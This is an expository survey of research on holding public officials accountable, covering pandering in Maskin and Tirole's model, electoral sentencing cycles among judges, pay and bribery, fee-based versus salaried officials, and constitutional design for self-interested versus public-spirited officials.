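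Maskin and Tirole would leave decisions about war to politicians rather than judges, because the large legacy at stake raises the immediate gain from acting on one's own view and makes pandering less tempting. They would give technical questions to judges, partly because investigation takes effort. The politician with δ at 0.88 would not pander if she already knew the right answer. But if she shares the public's aims, she would put in effort worth only about 0.8 to find it, because the discovery helps her only if she then acts on it and loses her job. If finding out takes more effort than that, she takes the popular action without investigating. A judge with the same G would put in up to 4.5, which is G multiplied by the 0.45 chance that the popular action is wrong.

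A constitution could weaken the incentive to pander by making popular decisions a less certain way to stay in office. With δ at 1.2, suppose it used a lottery to keep an official who took the popular action only five times in six, and always removed one who took the unpopular action. Her expected gain from pandering would then exactly equal what she gave up, so she might as well follow her own judgement, and the public would expect about 1.418, slightly more than from a judge. But one time in six, voters would have to dismiss an official they had just come to trust more, and they can't commit themselves to doing that, much as the collector couldn't commit himself to honest bills. Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, considers such a rule most likely unenforceable.

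### When voters find out in time

The case for elections is much stronger when results arrive before the vote. Let q be the chance that voters learn by then whether the first decision was right, and suppose δ is 2 and q is 0.8. In units of G, an official who prefers the wrong action gets 1 now from taking it, plus at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from the chance that nobody finds out and she stays in office, for a total of at most 1.4. Doing the right thing gives her at least 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so she does it, as does every other official. The public can expect 1 + π = 1.70 right decisions, compared with 1.40 from the judge.

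Maskin and Tirole call this forward-looking pandering, because the politician is courting voters who will know more than today's voters do. It can occur when δq is above 1. Strong ambition now disciplines her, although it made her worse than the judge when voters learned nothing. It does so only while she still faces an election, and the election doesn't remove bad officials, because they have all behaved well. If feedback is slower, there may be an equilibrium in which officials with the wrong aims sometimes do the right thing when it is also popular, which is still better than having a judge decide. Ordinary pandering may also persist.

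Elections are better suited to decisions whose results voters soon see, such as a mayor's road repairs, than to a pension rule whose costs appear in thirty years. By setting up an office to evaluate its work, a government can make voters more likely to learn whether a decision was good before they vote. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that these evaluators should not face election themselves, because they too might pander to voters.

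### Majorities and minorities

In the model so far, all voters want the same thing. Alexander Hamilton defended permanent tenure for judges in *The Federalist* partly because courts would have to resist a legislature that oppressed people. To include this concern, Maskin and Tirole add a majority that wants one action and a minority that wants the other. With probability x, the majority's action is better for society as a whole by B. Otherwise it does net harm L. Some officials side with the majority, some with the minority, and the rest weigh both groups fairly.

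Suppose B is 1, L is 3, and 40% of officials side with the majority, 20% with the minority and 40% with neither. The table gives the expected benefit to society over two periods, assuming the politician doesn't pander.

| Chance that the majority should prevail | Referendum | Politician | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.40 |

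Voters remove any politician who sides with the minority, even a fair-minded one who did so because the minority was right. This does the most harm when the minority is often right, which is why the judge is the best choice in the first row. In the last row, the minority rarely has the better case, and the judge gives it too much weight. Maskin and Tirole read the US Constitution as a way of telling these situations apart. A dispute about a constitutional right is a sign that a minority may be in danger, and it goes to judges with life tenure. Most other questions stay with elected officials.

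### Elected judges

Some American states elect their judges and others appoint them. Maskin and Tirole cite a comparison by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that workers file more employment-discrimination charges where judges face re-election. Among states that appoint judges, those with life terms have the fewest charges. Besley and Payne think the judges' incentives explain this better than the kind of person who becomes a judge. But a count of charges is indirect evidence about rulings, and states that elect judges differ from the others in many ways. Maskin and Tirole also cite work suggesting that elected judges are more independent, which would make sense if appointed judges try to please whoever appoints them.

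Following the same judges as an election approaches is more informative. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there face a yes-or-no retention vote every ten years, with no opponent. They gave significantly longer sentences the closer they were to the vote. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 extra years of prison to this effect, or roughly a month to six weeks per sentence on average.

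Huber and Gordon argue that elected judges become harsher, whatever their own or their voters' views, because voters hear mostly about leniency. Newspapers report crimes committed soon after a short sentence. Overly harsh sentences are harder to notice, because almost every prisoner complains of too long a sentence and proof of a wrongful one takes years to emerge. Huber and Gordon describe an experiment in which nearly everyone who read a newspaper account of a case wanted a harsher sentence, but far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. If that holds generally, these judges are following an opinion that voters would change if they knew more, which is pandering in Maskin and Tirole's sense.

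Other states show similar cycles. *Crime, punishment, and politics* (Berdejó and Yuchtman, 2013) found that judges in Washington gave about 10% more prison time for serious crimes when their next election was close than when it was furthest away. Discretionary departures above the guideline range rose by 50%. North Carolina makes its judges rotate between districts, and *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* found that they gave longer sentences as elections approached only when they were sitting in the district that would vote on them and had an opponent. If judges grew stricter with experience, or if crimes were worse in election years, the same judges should have been harsher in other districts too.

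These results establish that upcoming elections influence the sentences judges give, but not which sentences were wrong. A sentence should not depend on when the judge faces election, so if the cases are alike, at least some defendants received the wrong sentence.

The pattern is less general than these studies suggest. Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, collected data from ten states and confirmed the cycles in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, but found no significant cycle in the other seven. Virginia, one of the seven, appoints its judges, so no cycle would be expected there, but the other six hold elections of some kind. Whether incumbents face challengers was by far the best predictor of a cycle. This fits the model, in which pandering is worthwhile only if δ times the difference it makes to the chance of re-election exceeds 1. A judge whom nobody will oppose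 has little to gain from a harsh sentence, and so is insulated in practice despite the election.

Challengers can't be the whole explanation. Kentucky, Alabama and Tennessee had challengers in about a third of their judicial races, much like Washington, but showed no significant cycle. Retention votes are also a puzzle, because judges rarely lose them. Pennsylvania has the cycle even though its judges face retention votes. But in Kansas, where some judges face retention votes and others partisan elections, Gordon and Huber found cycles only among those facing partisan elections, as Berdejo and Yuchtman (2012) report. Huber and Gordon explain Pennsylvania's cycle by arguing that one notorious case can end a judge's career. They cite researchers who surveyed 645 judges in ten states and concluded that retention elections shape judges' behaviour even though few judges lose.

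### Jobs after the bench

Judges of India's Supreme Court aren't elected. Since the 1990s the court has chosen its own new members, and they serve until they turn 65. The government can't offer them promotion, but it can offer them work after they retire, such as chairing the National Human Rights Commission. They are insulated while in office, but their next job can depend on the government, which is often a party in their cases.

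Aney, Dam and Ko's *Jobs for justice(s)* examined Supreme Court cases involving the government from 1999 to 2014. A judge who retires shortly before an election can expect less from the current government than one who retires earlier in its term, because the government may be gone before it can appoint him. Birthdays and the electoral calendar decide when a judge retires relative to an election, so judges' political sympathies should not differ systematically between the two groups. The paper found that the prospect of a job had a causal effect on rulings, and that the effect depended on the importance of the case and the timing of retirement.

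They also found that judges who wrote judgments in the government's favour were more likely to receive prestigious posts. Alone, this would be weaker evidence of an exchange of favours, because a government might prefer judges who already agree with it. Together, the two findings suggest such an exchange, though they can't show that any particular judge took part. *Active After Sunset* recounts that Ranjan Gogoi, who retired as chief justice in November 2019, became a member of parliament a few months later at the government's invitation. The timing drew attention to the practice, but it doesn't show what influenced his rulings.

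The simplest remedy would be to stop giving retired judges government posts, but Indian law reserves several important posts for them. Aney, Dam and Ko's 2017 draft discusses alternatives. Paying retired judges their full salary for life might do little, because they may want these posts more for the influence than for the money. Raising the retirement age would leave fewer judges wanting another job. Filling the posts by a fixed rule, such as date of retirement, would directly remove the link between rulings and rewards. A two-year cooling-off period would work best for judges who retire less than two years before an election, since they couldn't know which party would be making appointments when they became eligible.

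India makes retired civil servants wait a year before taking commercial jobs, according to ISAS's *Preserving Judicial Independence in India*. The paper also describes a 2023 request that the Supreme Court impose a two-year wait on senior judges. PTI's *Cooling-off period not needed for good judges post retirement* (2026) reported that the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, rejected a mandatory wait for judges in May 2026.

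### What insulation leaves an official free to do

Even complete insulation from voters and governments would not give an official the right aims. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the judge's 1.40 is an average across the seven judges in ten who get both decisions right and the three who get both wrong, and the public can do nothing about those three. The judge's private aim also need not be a sincere view of the law. Maskin and Tirole allow that G may include what an interest group does for the official in return for favours. The federal judges who appeared to favour firms in industries where they held shares had life tenure, which protected them from presidents and voters but did not remove their financial interest in those industries.

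Shorter single terms spread the risk. If two judges make one decision each, the expected total is still 1.40, but the chance of getting both decisions wrong falls from 30% to 9%. A public that fears the worst outcome would prefer shorter terms, though each new judge needs time to learn the work.

Another response is to give insulated officials less to decide. Suppose the public could keep an existing policy that is worth some amount between 0 and 1 in each period. In the example, the public should let a judge depart from that policy only if the policy is worth less than 0.70. The threshold is 0.71 for a politician who doesn't pander, because voters also learn something about her from her decision. The difference is small, but Maskin and Tirole think it helps explain why the US Supreme Court may rule only on cases that others bring, and must apply existing law, while Congress sets its own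 agenda.

The Italian cities relied on the inquiry at the end of the podestà's term. It gave him a reason not to take bribes that someone could prove, and a reason not to offend anyone who might sit on the panel.

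## Pay and penalties

The Italian cities could fine a podestà at the end of his term. An official with a permanent post can also lose the post, and the government sets its salary. Money is the interest that institutions can control most directly, because a legislature can set salaries and fines but can't control officials' friendships. Argentina, Georgia, Ghana, Peru and Singapore have all raised officials' pay to curb corruption, according to *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper. The popular argument for higher pay is that badly paid officials take bribes to get by, while economists argue that a well-paid official has more to lose.

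### How much extra pay honesty takes

Suppose a building inspector can take a bribe b for passing an unsafe building. The job pays w, and the inspector's next best job pays v. With chance q somebody detects the bribe, and the inspector then loses both the bribe and the job, and earns v elsewhere. Otherwise the inspector keeps w + b. An honest inspector earns w, so honesty pays when

w ≥ qv + (1 − q)(w + b)

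Taking (1 − q)w from both sides and dividing by q gives

w − v ≥ b(1 − q)/q

A wage premium, the amount by which a job pays more than the alternative, deters bribery if an official's expected loss from being caught is at least as large as the expected gain from the bribe. This condition comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. Suppose an inspector is offered a £1,000 bribe and the chance of detection is one in ten. The inspector has a nine-in-ten chance of gaining £1,000, worth £900 on average. The one-in-ten chance of losing the job must therefore cost at least £900 on average, so the premium must be at least £9,000. If the chance of detection is one half, £1,000 is enough. If it is one in a hundred, the premium must be £99,000, and if nobody ever checks, no premium is enough.

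The premium can include everything the official would lose with the job. Ignoring interest, £3,000 a year for three more years would deter as much as £9,000 at once, so the same salary deters less as retirement approaches, unless dismissal also means losing the pension. The loss can also include future bribes. *Corruption Lecture* (Olken, 2017) describes a study by Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar of an Indian public works programme in which officials put invented workers on the payroll. When officials became able to steal more from one type of project, they stole less from the other, apparently because they now had a more lucrative job to protect.

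A fine deters corruption just as a pay premium does. If a corrupt inspector who is caught must also pay £4,000, the premium can fall from £9,000 to £5,000. Fines cost the public less than high salaries, but officials can't pay more than they own.

Wrongful dismissals raise the premium needed to keep inspectors honest. Suppose the employer wrongly dismisses one honest inspector in twenty while still catching one corrupt inspector in ten. Honesty then does less to protect an inspector's job, so the premium needed to deter a £1,000 bribe doubles to £18,000.

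A job with a large premium pays more than the work requires, and Becker and Stigler suggested that the state recover the difference by selling the job. The inspector would pay £9,000 on appointment and get it back through higher wages. The premium would then cost the state nothing, so in theory the state could make it enormous and save money by auditing very rarely. But Olken points out that a government holding large entry fees would gain by firing people without cause.

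The chance of detection may also depend on colleagues. Olken describes a case in which it equals the share of officials who are honest. If the bribe and the premium are each £1,000, an official does better to be honest when more than half of the others are, and better to take the bribe when fewer are. Two offices with identical pay and rules can therefore end up with one mostly honest and the other mostly corrupt. Hurwicz's inspectors, who shared their bribes with their supervisors, worked in a corrupt office. A short crackdown that gets more than half of an office's officials to be honest could have a lasting effect.

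### Syringes and saline in Buenos Aires

The formula implies that a pay premium is useless if nobody checks and unnecessary if checks always succeed, so it should make the most difference when checks sometimes succeed. Buenos Aires provided a chance to test this in the 1990s, when each of the city's 33 public hospitals bought its own supplies through a purchasing manager. *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina* (Schargrodsky, Mera and Weinschelbaum, 2000) found that for a typical standard good, such as needles, gauze or saline, the highest price paid was nearly five times the lowest.

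On 9 September 1996 the city's health department ordered the hospitals to report what they paid. From October it sent every hospital a comparison naming those that had paid the most and the least. Prices began to fall in September, before the first comparison went out, so the managers were not simply learning where to find better deals. Schargrodsky and colleagues conclude that the managers either became less corrupt or began to work harder, but it isn't possible to tell which from the prices.

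Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, analysed 544 of these purchases. Prices were about 15% lower than before the crackdown in the first nine months, which they treated as a period of intense monitoring, and about 10% lower in the next seven, which they treated as a period of moderate monitoring. They also estimated how much each manager would have earned elsewhere. U4's *Pay for honesty?* (2008) puts the average salary at $1,295 a month, about $375 more than the outside wage.

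When they ignored the phases, they found no link between a manager's premium and the prices the hospital paid. When they separated the phases, the premium had no significant effect in the first, but in the second, 10% higher pay relative to the outside wage was associated with prices about 2.5% lower. The formula predicts this pattern, but the evidence is not strong. The estimate for the first phase was also negative, and too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the later one. Wages did not change during the study, so it compares hospitals that already paid their managers differently, although the method accounts for fixed differences between hospitals. Olken considers the study perhaps convincing but probably not the last word.

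The department also never used the comparisons to reward or punish anyone, and according to U4 no purchasing manager was fired, disciplined or even investigated while it was collecting the prices. The managers did not know at the start that they would go unpunished. A threat that nobody carries out tends to lose its effect, which may be why prices recovered.

U4 also describes a study of Venezuelan hospitals, where those that paid their purchasing managers more also paid more for supplies. Hospital staff estimated that graft in purchasing had only a 31% chance of being detected, and 40% of hospitals said they had never investigated the possibility. The researchers speculated that some directors and purchasing managers were colluding to take money from their hospitals through both high salaries and inflated prices.

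### Doubling police pay in Ghana

In July 2010 Ghana doubled the salaries of its police, partly to stop them from taking bribes on the highways. An American aid project was already asking lorry drivers on the road between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, to write down every stop, delay and payment. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2016), in *Do higher salaries lower petty corruption?*, used records from more than 2,100 trips to compare Ghana's police with customs officers on the same roads, whose pay had not doubled, and with officers across the border. All the lorries had their papers in order, so the payments were unlikely to be legitimate fines.

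The police became more demanding. Compared with customs officers, they spent 19% longer seeking each bribe, and the bribes were 25% to 28% larger. They let lorries through without payment at 19% of stops, up from 10%, but they also stopped lorries more often. Drivers therefore paid about as many bribes per trip as before and spent more in total.

The size of the increase in bribes is somewhat uncertain, because police bribes may already have been rising relative to customs bribes before the raise. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang found the same effects when they used only data from mid-2009 to the end of 2011, and they point out that even if an earlier trend had merely continued, the raise did not reduce bribery.

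If Ghana's police faced almost no risk of dismissal, the formula predicts that a raise would have no effect, not that it would make things worse. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang suggest that officials compare their income with what they think they should earn, and that the raise increased the police's expectations by more than their pay. They also consider that relatives may have asked better-paid officers for more money, but think this is unlikely to be the full explanation.

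A pay cut in Romania seems to have increased corruption among teachers, as most people would expect. In 2010 the government cut the pay of all public employees, including teachers, by 25% shortly before a high-stakes school exam. In *The Impact of an Unexpected Wage Cut on Corruption*, Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut (2014) compared public schools with private ones, whose teachers kept their pay. Scores in public schools rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to private schools, and most of the rise came from schools in the most corrupt counties. Pupils are unlikely to have learned that much more in so short a time, so Borcan and colleagues treat the rise as a sign of cheating and bribery. The cut left teachers with less to lose and with less than they were used to, so the result fits both Becker and Stigler's account and Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang's.

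The wider evidence is also mixed. *Money matters*, a review of earlier studies, calls the link between officials' pay and corruption surprisingly weak. Pay may also affect who applies for the job, separately from any effect on current officials' behaviour. On the evidence so far, raising salaries is unlikely to reduce corruption much without a real chance of catching and dismissing corrupt officials.

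### Paying by the case

A wage premium rewards an official for not being caught. Governments can instead reward results directly, which works best when they can measure the result they want. Olken describes a scheme that paid teachers according to attendance and improved both their attendance and their pupils' test scores. A similar scheme for nurses worked at first, but the nurses learned to exploit loopholes such as excused absences.

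Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its workers respond strongly to bonuses. Most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. Suppose half of all restaurant kitchens have a hidden hazard. An inspector who spends two hours in a kitchen always finds it, while one who spends half an hour finds it one time in ten. In a 40-hour week, an inspector on a salary makes 20 careful visits and finds 10 hazards on average. If the city instead pays her £10 per visit, she can earn most by making 80 quick visits, which find only 4 hazards on average and leave the kitchens more dangerous.

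An official will generally work on two tasks only if another hour on either is equally worthwhile to them. If the designer can't measure one task, and so can't pay for it, any bonus on the other upsets this balance, so the best bonus may be zero. This assumes the inspector would do reasonable work on a salary alone. If she would otherwise stay at home, the 4 hazards are better than none.

Prosecutors are a more serious case, because part of their job is to notice when a defendant is innocent. In nineteenth-century America they often received a fee for each conviction, so a prosecutor who spent an afternoon confirming an alibi would lose the fee. Paying the same amount for dropped cases would remove the bias towards conviction, but prosecutors would then earn most by choosing whichever outcome was quicker. The fee ought to depend on whether the decision was right, but whoever paid it would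 need to know the right decision already.

The best argument for paying inspectors by the case is that the payment can exceed a bribe. If a factory faces a £5,000 fine for pollution, it will pay up to £5,000 to keep the inspector quiet, and a salaried inspector gains nothing by reporting it. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (1995) argues that where a bribe would profit both sides, the reward for reporting should be worth more to the inspector than the bribe. But a £5,000 reward also gives the inspector a reason to report a clean factory, or to demand money from its owner for not doing so.

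Becker and Stigler went further and proposed that private enforcers should catch offenders, prosecute them and keep the whole fine. Enforcers who lost in court would pay the defendant's legal costs, to discourage flimsy cases. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that this would lead to too much enforcement even if no innocent person were ever convicted. Suppose an offence does £100 of harm. To save on policing, the state catches one offender in ten and fines that person £1,000, so offenders pay £100 on average. But a private enforcer who keeps the fine will spend up to £1,000 to catch someone who did £100 of harm. A salaried police force can ignore the size of the fine when it decides how hard to look. Landes and Posner also note that England relied on bounties and shared fines for centuries and gradually gave them up during the nineteenth century.

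### How American officials came to have salaries

The United States also gave up paying officials through fees and bounties. In the nineteenth century many American officials worked for profit. Tax collectors took a percentage of the evaded taxes they uncovered, and clerks who granted citizenship charged a fee for each new citizen. In *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government*, Parrillo (2014) distinguishes fees, which came from people who wanted something such as a pension or a homestead, from bounties, which rewarded officials for acting against people who wanted to be left alone.

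Fees made officials attentive, because the people they served were paying customers, who could add a little for faster service. But fees also let officials with a monopoly overcharge, and raise money without the legislature's consent. Between about 1775 and 1850, legislatures increasingly fixed the prices by statute. The price lists couldn't keep up with the growing variety of official business, so officials and the public made side deals, which the statutes had made illegal. Lawmakers eventually banned the fees and paid salaries instead, a crude rule but easy to administer.

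Fees also influenced how officials read the law. Clerks interpreted the citizenship rules generously, and land officers did the same for settlers claiming homesteads. This lasted while the applicants were the only organised interest group. Around 1900, opponents of immigration and supporters of conservation began to lobby for salaried officials, who could refuse an application without losing income.

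Fee-paid clerks naturalised people much faster and more willingly than the salaried officials who replaced them, and the fees were often low enough for poor applicants. Whether the switch to salaries was a loss depends partly on how many of those applicants met the legal conditions. According to a Boston Review essay on Parrillo's book, Adam Smith made a similar case for fee-paid courts, arguing that competition for fees encouraged them to be quick and impartial. But plaintiffs usually choose where to sue, so a court that competes for fees has a reason to please them.

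Bounties had a different history. They gave people a reason to enforce unpopular laws. Until the mid-nineteenth century, part-time local officials enforced most laws. They earned little or nothing and served out of duty to their neighbours, which worked when the neighbours agreed with the law. Then legislatures introduced high tariffs, excise taxes, steep property taxes and bans on alcohol and gambling. Many communities resented these laws, and few part-time officials were willing to enforce them against people they knew.

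They produced a great deal of enforcement, but according to Parrillo they did not reduce resistance to these laws and may have increased it. He argues that people comply more readily when they believe an official is disinterested, and he cites modern research on why people obey authorities. Lawmakers therefore moved to salaries in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries so that officials would seem less selfish. The history alone can't prove his explanation, since there is no comparison group and much else about government was changing.

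Parrillo rejects the usual explanation that salaries arrived as part of modern bureaucracy, along with secure careers and control from above. In many American offices, secure careers and control from above came long after salaries, or never came. Salaries removed a reward without replacing it with a better one, so officials lost the incentive to serve people quickly and to pursue those who resisted. Some of that incentive has returned outside government. Since Congress revised the False Claims Act in 1986, lawsuits by private citizens against contractors who defraud the government have become common, and those who bring them can profit. Parrillo suggests that the state can still present itself as disinterested because these citizens are not officials.

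American district attorneys also stopped receiving fees for convictions, but they still have to stand for election every few years, and convictions may help them keep the job.

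## Public spirit and the selection of officials

The wage-premium formula assumes every inspector will take a bribe whenever it pays. Many wouldn't, so whoever writes the rules has to decide how far to plan for honest inspectors and how far for the rest. Hume advised planning as if every official were a knave. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, the economists Brennan and Buchanan (1985) defended his advice for anyone choosing between constitutions.

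The argument depends on three premises: nobody can reliably see an official's motives, bad officials do more harm than unusually good ones make up for, and rules that restrain bad officials do little harm to good ones. Critics have mostly attacked the third premise.

### Planning for knaves

Brennan and Buchanan compare a constitution to a contract with a builder. A customer who must pay in advance asks about the builder's reputation and won't hire him if he seems likely to cheat. The lawyer who drafts the contract still assumes the builder will cheat if he can, because the contract exists to cover that case. Voters can likewise think well of a minister and still want rules that would work if they were wrong about her. The comparison doesn't show how detailed the rules should be, since a long contract with an honest builder wastes money.

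Their argument about harm is more precise, and ferries can illustrate it. Suppose each of several towns has a harbour master who sets the ferry fare and keeps whatever he charges above cost. For every £1 he adds, 100 people stop crossing. The money he takes from the remaining passengers only changes hands, but the lost crossings are a loss to the town. If he adds £2, 200 people stay at home who would have gained an average of £1 each from crossing at cost, a loss of £200. If he adds £4, 400 people lose an average of £2 each, or £800 in total, so doubling the overcharge quadruples the loss.

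Suppose half the harbour masters overcharge by £4 and half don't overcharge at all. A designer who planned for the average overcharge of £2 would expect a loss of £200 per town, but the true average loss is £400. To predict that loss using a single typical harbour master, the designer would have to assume an overcharge of about £2.83, which is worse than the average but better than the knaves. Brennan and Buchanan accept that the right model is only somewhat closer to the worst case than the average is. Their arithmetic therefore supports more suspicion than the record of past officials would suggest, but it doesn't support assuming that every man is a knave.

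Kornhauser (2002), in *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, points out that a designer can predict how a rule would work under each kind of motive and weight the results by how likely each kind is. This method needs no imaginary official, and for the ferries it gives £400 directly.

This requires some idea of how many knaves there are. Vermeule, in *Precautionary Constitutionalism*, says that designers who lack this information might choose the rules whose worst possible result is least bad, and so plan as if every official will be bad. But Kornhauser notes that self-interest isn't the worst motive. An official who enjoyed hurting people would do more damage than one who wanted their money, so a designer who planned for the worst would plan for malice.

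Brennan and Buchanan also argue that selfishness spreads. In their example, two people each choose whether to cooperate. Acting selfishly earns a player $1 more than cooperating if the other cooperates, and $20 more if the other does not. A mildly generous player, who values each dollar the other receives at ten cents, will cooperate with somebody sure to do the same. She will cooperate with strangers only if she expects about nine in ten of them to cooperate. A few selfish people can therefore make everybody behave selfishly. The nine-in-ten threshold depends on the payoffs in the example, and a smaller penalty for misplaced trust would lower it. Kornhauser replies that whether selfish behaviour drives out other kinds depends on the details, and that in some models the cooperators survive or even take over.

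### What the rules cost good officials

In Farrant and Paganelli (2005), *Are Two Knaves Better than One?*, writing rules for knaves appears safer than writing them for angels. Rules written for knaves are unnecessary or somewhat wasteful if officials turn out to be angels, but rules written for angels are disastrous if officials turn out to be knaves.

Rules that restrain self-interested officials sometimes also hinder useful action. Brennan and Buchanan admit that a constitutional ban on budget deficits, which would stop politicians from buying votes with borrowed money, might also stop a far-sighted government from steadying the economy. Similarly, requiring three signatures before a town official can spend more than £500 prevents some theft but also delays the hiring of pumps during a flood.

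Vermeule's *Optimizing Constitutionalism* draws on the American debate of the 1780s over whether to ban standing armies in peacetime. Opponents of the proposed constitution feared that rulers would turn an army on the people. Alexander Hamilton replied that a country without one would invite invasion, which would destroy liberty just as surely. Vermeule concludes that designers should weigh all the dangers, including those that precautions create, and accept that even the best design will allow some abuse. This approach still allows strict rules where the weighing favours them.

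Good motives can also upset rules designed for selfish people. Kornhauser describes Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein's model of a panel of experts who must judge a case. If each expert cares only about voting with the winning side, no set of rules can ensure the best decision. If each cares only that the decision is right, the best decision is one equilibrium, but at least one other equilibrium is worse. If each wants the right decision and also wants her own opinion to prevail, there are rules under which the best decision is the only equilibrium.

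### Crowding out

All these costs arise even if the rules do not change officials' motives. *Crowding out* occurs when rewards, penalties or controls weaken a person's moral or public-spirited motives. Frey (1997), in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, argued that laws based on distrust risk destroying the goodwill that citizens and politicians have towards the state.

*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) summarises two explanations from psychologists. People who feel that somebody else controls their conduct stop supplying a motive of their own, because the rule already provides one. People whose good faith goes unacknowledged think less of themselves and try less hard. *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design wich Promote Compliance* (Tena-Sánchez, 2011) sets out further explanations from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Most people in a library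 never consider stealing a book, but a prominent penalty may put the idea into their heads and suggest that other readers are stealing.

In a well-known case, six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late. Parents then came late about twice as often, and continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. The fine seems to have turned lateness from an imposition on the staff into a service parents could buy. The economist Bowles uses the case to argue that policies that assume people are selfish can be self-defeating. But a much larger fine might have worked, and officials may not respond as parents did.

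Frey and colleagues looked for crowding out by estimating how much income people hid from the tax authorities in Swiss cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978. In the cantons where citizens had the most direct say through meetings and referendums, the hidden share was 7.7 percentage points below the average. Where they had the least, it was 4 points above. The estimates controlled for audits, fines, tax rates and income. But cantons didn't acquire their constitutions at random, and people who are willing to pay taxes may also be more likely to insist on voting about them. Giving citizens a direct say also relies less on trust than it seems to, because a referendum that can overturn a law is a check on politicians.

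### An experiment on control

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect better. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired students in Zurich as agents and principals. The agent received 120 points and decided how many to give up. The principal started with nothing and received two points for every point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free. A selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise, so if all agents were selfish, principals would always earn more by setting one.

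Agents gave less on average when principals imposed a minimum than when they left them free. With a minimum of 5 points, agents gave about 12 under control and about 25 when free. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 17 and 23, and with a minimum of 20, about 25 and 27. Each agent stated a choice for both situations, so the figures compare the same people. Many agents said they took control as a sign of distrust. Most principals seem to have foreseen this and left the agents free.

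Control forced selfish agents up to the minimum but led generous ones to cut back. The principal got more from the selfish agents as the minimum rose, which is why the gap nearly closed at a minimum of 20. Weak control is therefore the worst kind, since it offends the generous agents and gets little from the others.

*Hidden Costs of Control* (Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner, 2012) repeated the 5-point and 10-point versions four times, with 476 participants. It again found that control discouraged some agents, but usually not by enough to make it backfire. Crowding out seems to be real, but its size varies between groups, and a designer can't assume it will outweigh a rule's benefit.

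*Legitimacy of Control* (2011), by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, reports experiments in which control did less damage when it was not aimed at one particular agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned. Constitutional rules usually meet both conditions. A town that makes all its cashiers count the till in front of a witness is protecting its own money without accusing anyone. A cashier would have good reason to resent the rule if it applied only to her.

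Pettit's proposals, as Tena-Sánchez reports them, fit this evidence fairly well. He would start by screening out people and options that are likely to cause trouble, as courts do when they let the parties object to a juror with an interest in the case. He would then use mild sanctions that imply no accusation, and harsh ones only for those who keep offending. But officials who hide their offences well never reach the harsh sanctions. Starting with mild ones suits offences that somebody is likely to notice, and bribery is often hard to detect.

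### Who applies

Rules designed for knaves might make the average official worse by changing who wants the job, even if they change no one's character. Vermeule suggests that public-spirited people dislike working under suspicion more than knaves do. High salaries raise a similar worry, because they may attract people who care mainly about money.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested whether higher pay drives away public-spirited applicants. In 2011 a Mexican government programme was hiring about 350 people to work on development in some of the country's poorest municipalities. The researchers randomly assigned 106 recruitment sites to advertise a monthly salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos. More than 2,000 people applied. Applicants at the higher-salary sites scored better on an intelligence test and had earned more in their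 previous jobs. They scored no lower, and if anything higher, on questionnaires about their wish to serve the public. The higher salary also made people about 15 percentage points more likely to accept an offer. The experiment thus found no sign that higher pay drives away the public-spirited, although a questionnaire filled in by job applicants is a weak test of honesty.

In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang tested the honesty of 669 university students in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, and was paid more for higher numbers. Honest totals would average 147 and reach 173 about one time in a hundred, but roughly a third of the students reported totals that high. The totals can't show whether a particular student lied, but a group with higher totals must contain more lying. Students with higher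 totals were more likely to want a government job.

The result would matter little if cheating at dice were unrelated to corruption, so Hanna and Wang gave the same task to government nurses. Those who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work. Hanna and Wang also found that choosing the most able applicants would not have made the people hired more honest, which is discouraging for a country that selects its officials by examination.

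In Denmark, one of the least corrupt countries in the world, the pattern was reversed. For *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort, Nikolaj Harmon, Frederik Hjorth and Asmus Olsen gave a similar task to more than 800 Copenhagen students of law, economics and political science, subjects that often lead to government work. The students guessed the result of a die roll, saw the roll, and then reported their guess, earning more if it matched. An honest student would be right about one time in six. Those who wanted to work in the public sector cheated less. The cheats cared more about money and preferred the better-paid private sector. The researchers also asked which jobs the students would choose at different salaries, and found that higher public pay would attract more of the dishonest ones.

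So the share of knaves among officials depends partly on what the office offers, and designers need not take it as given. A government job that brings bribes appeals to people who would take them, while a modestly paid job with little to steal appeals to people who want the work for other reasons. An honest or a corrupt office can then stay that way, as in Olken's example of two offices with the same rules, one mostly honest and the other mostly corrupt. The two studies can't prove this explanation, because they measured students' preferences without following them into jobs, and because India and Denmark differ in many ways besides corruption.

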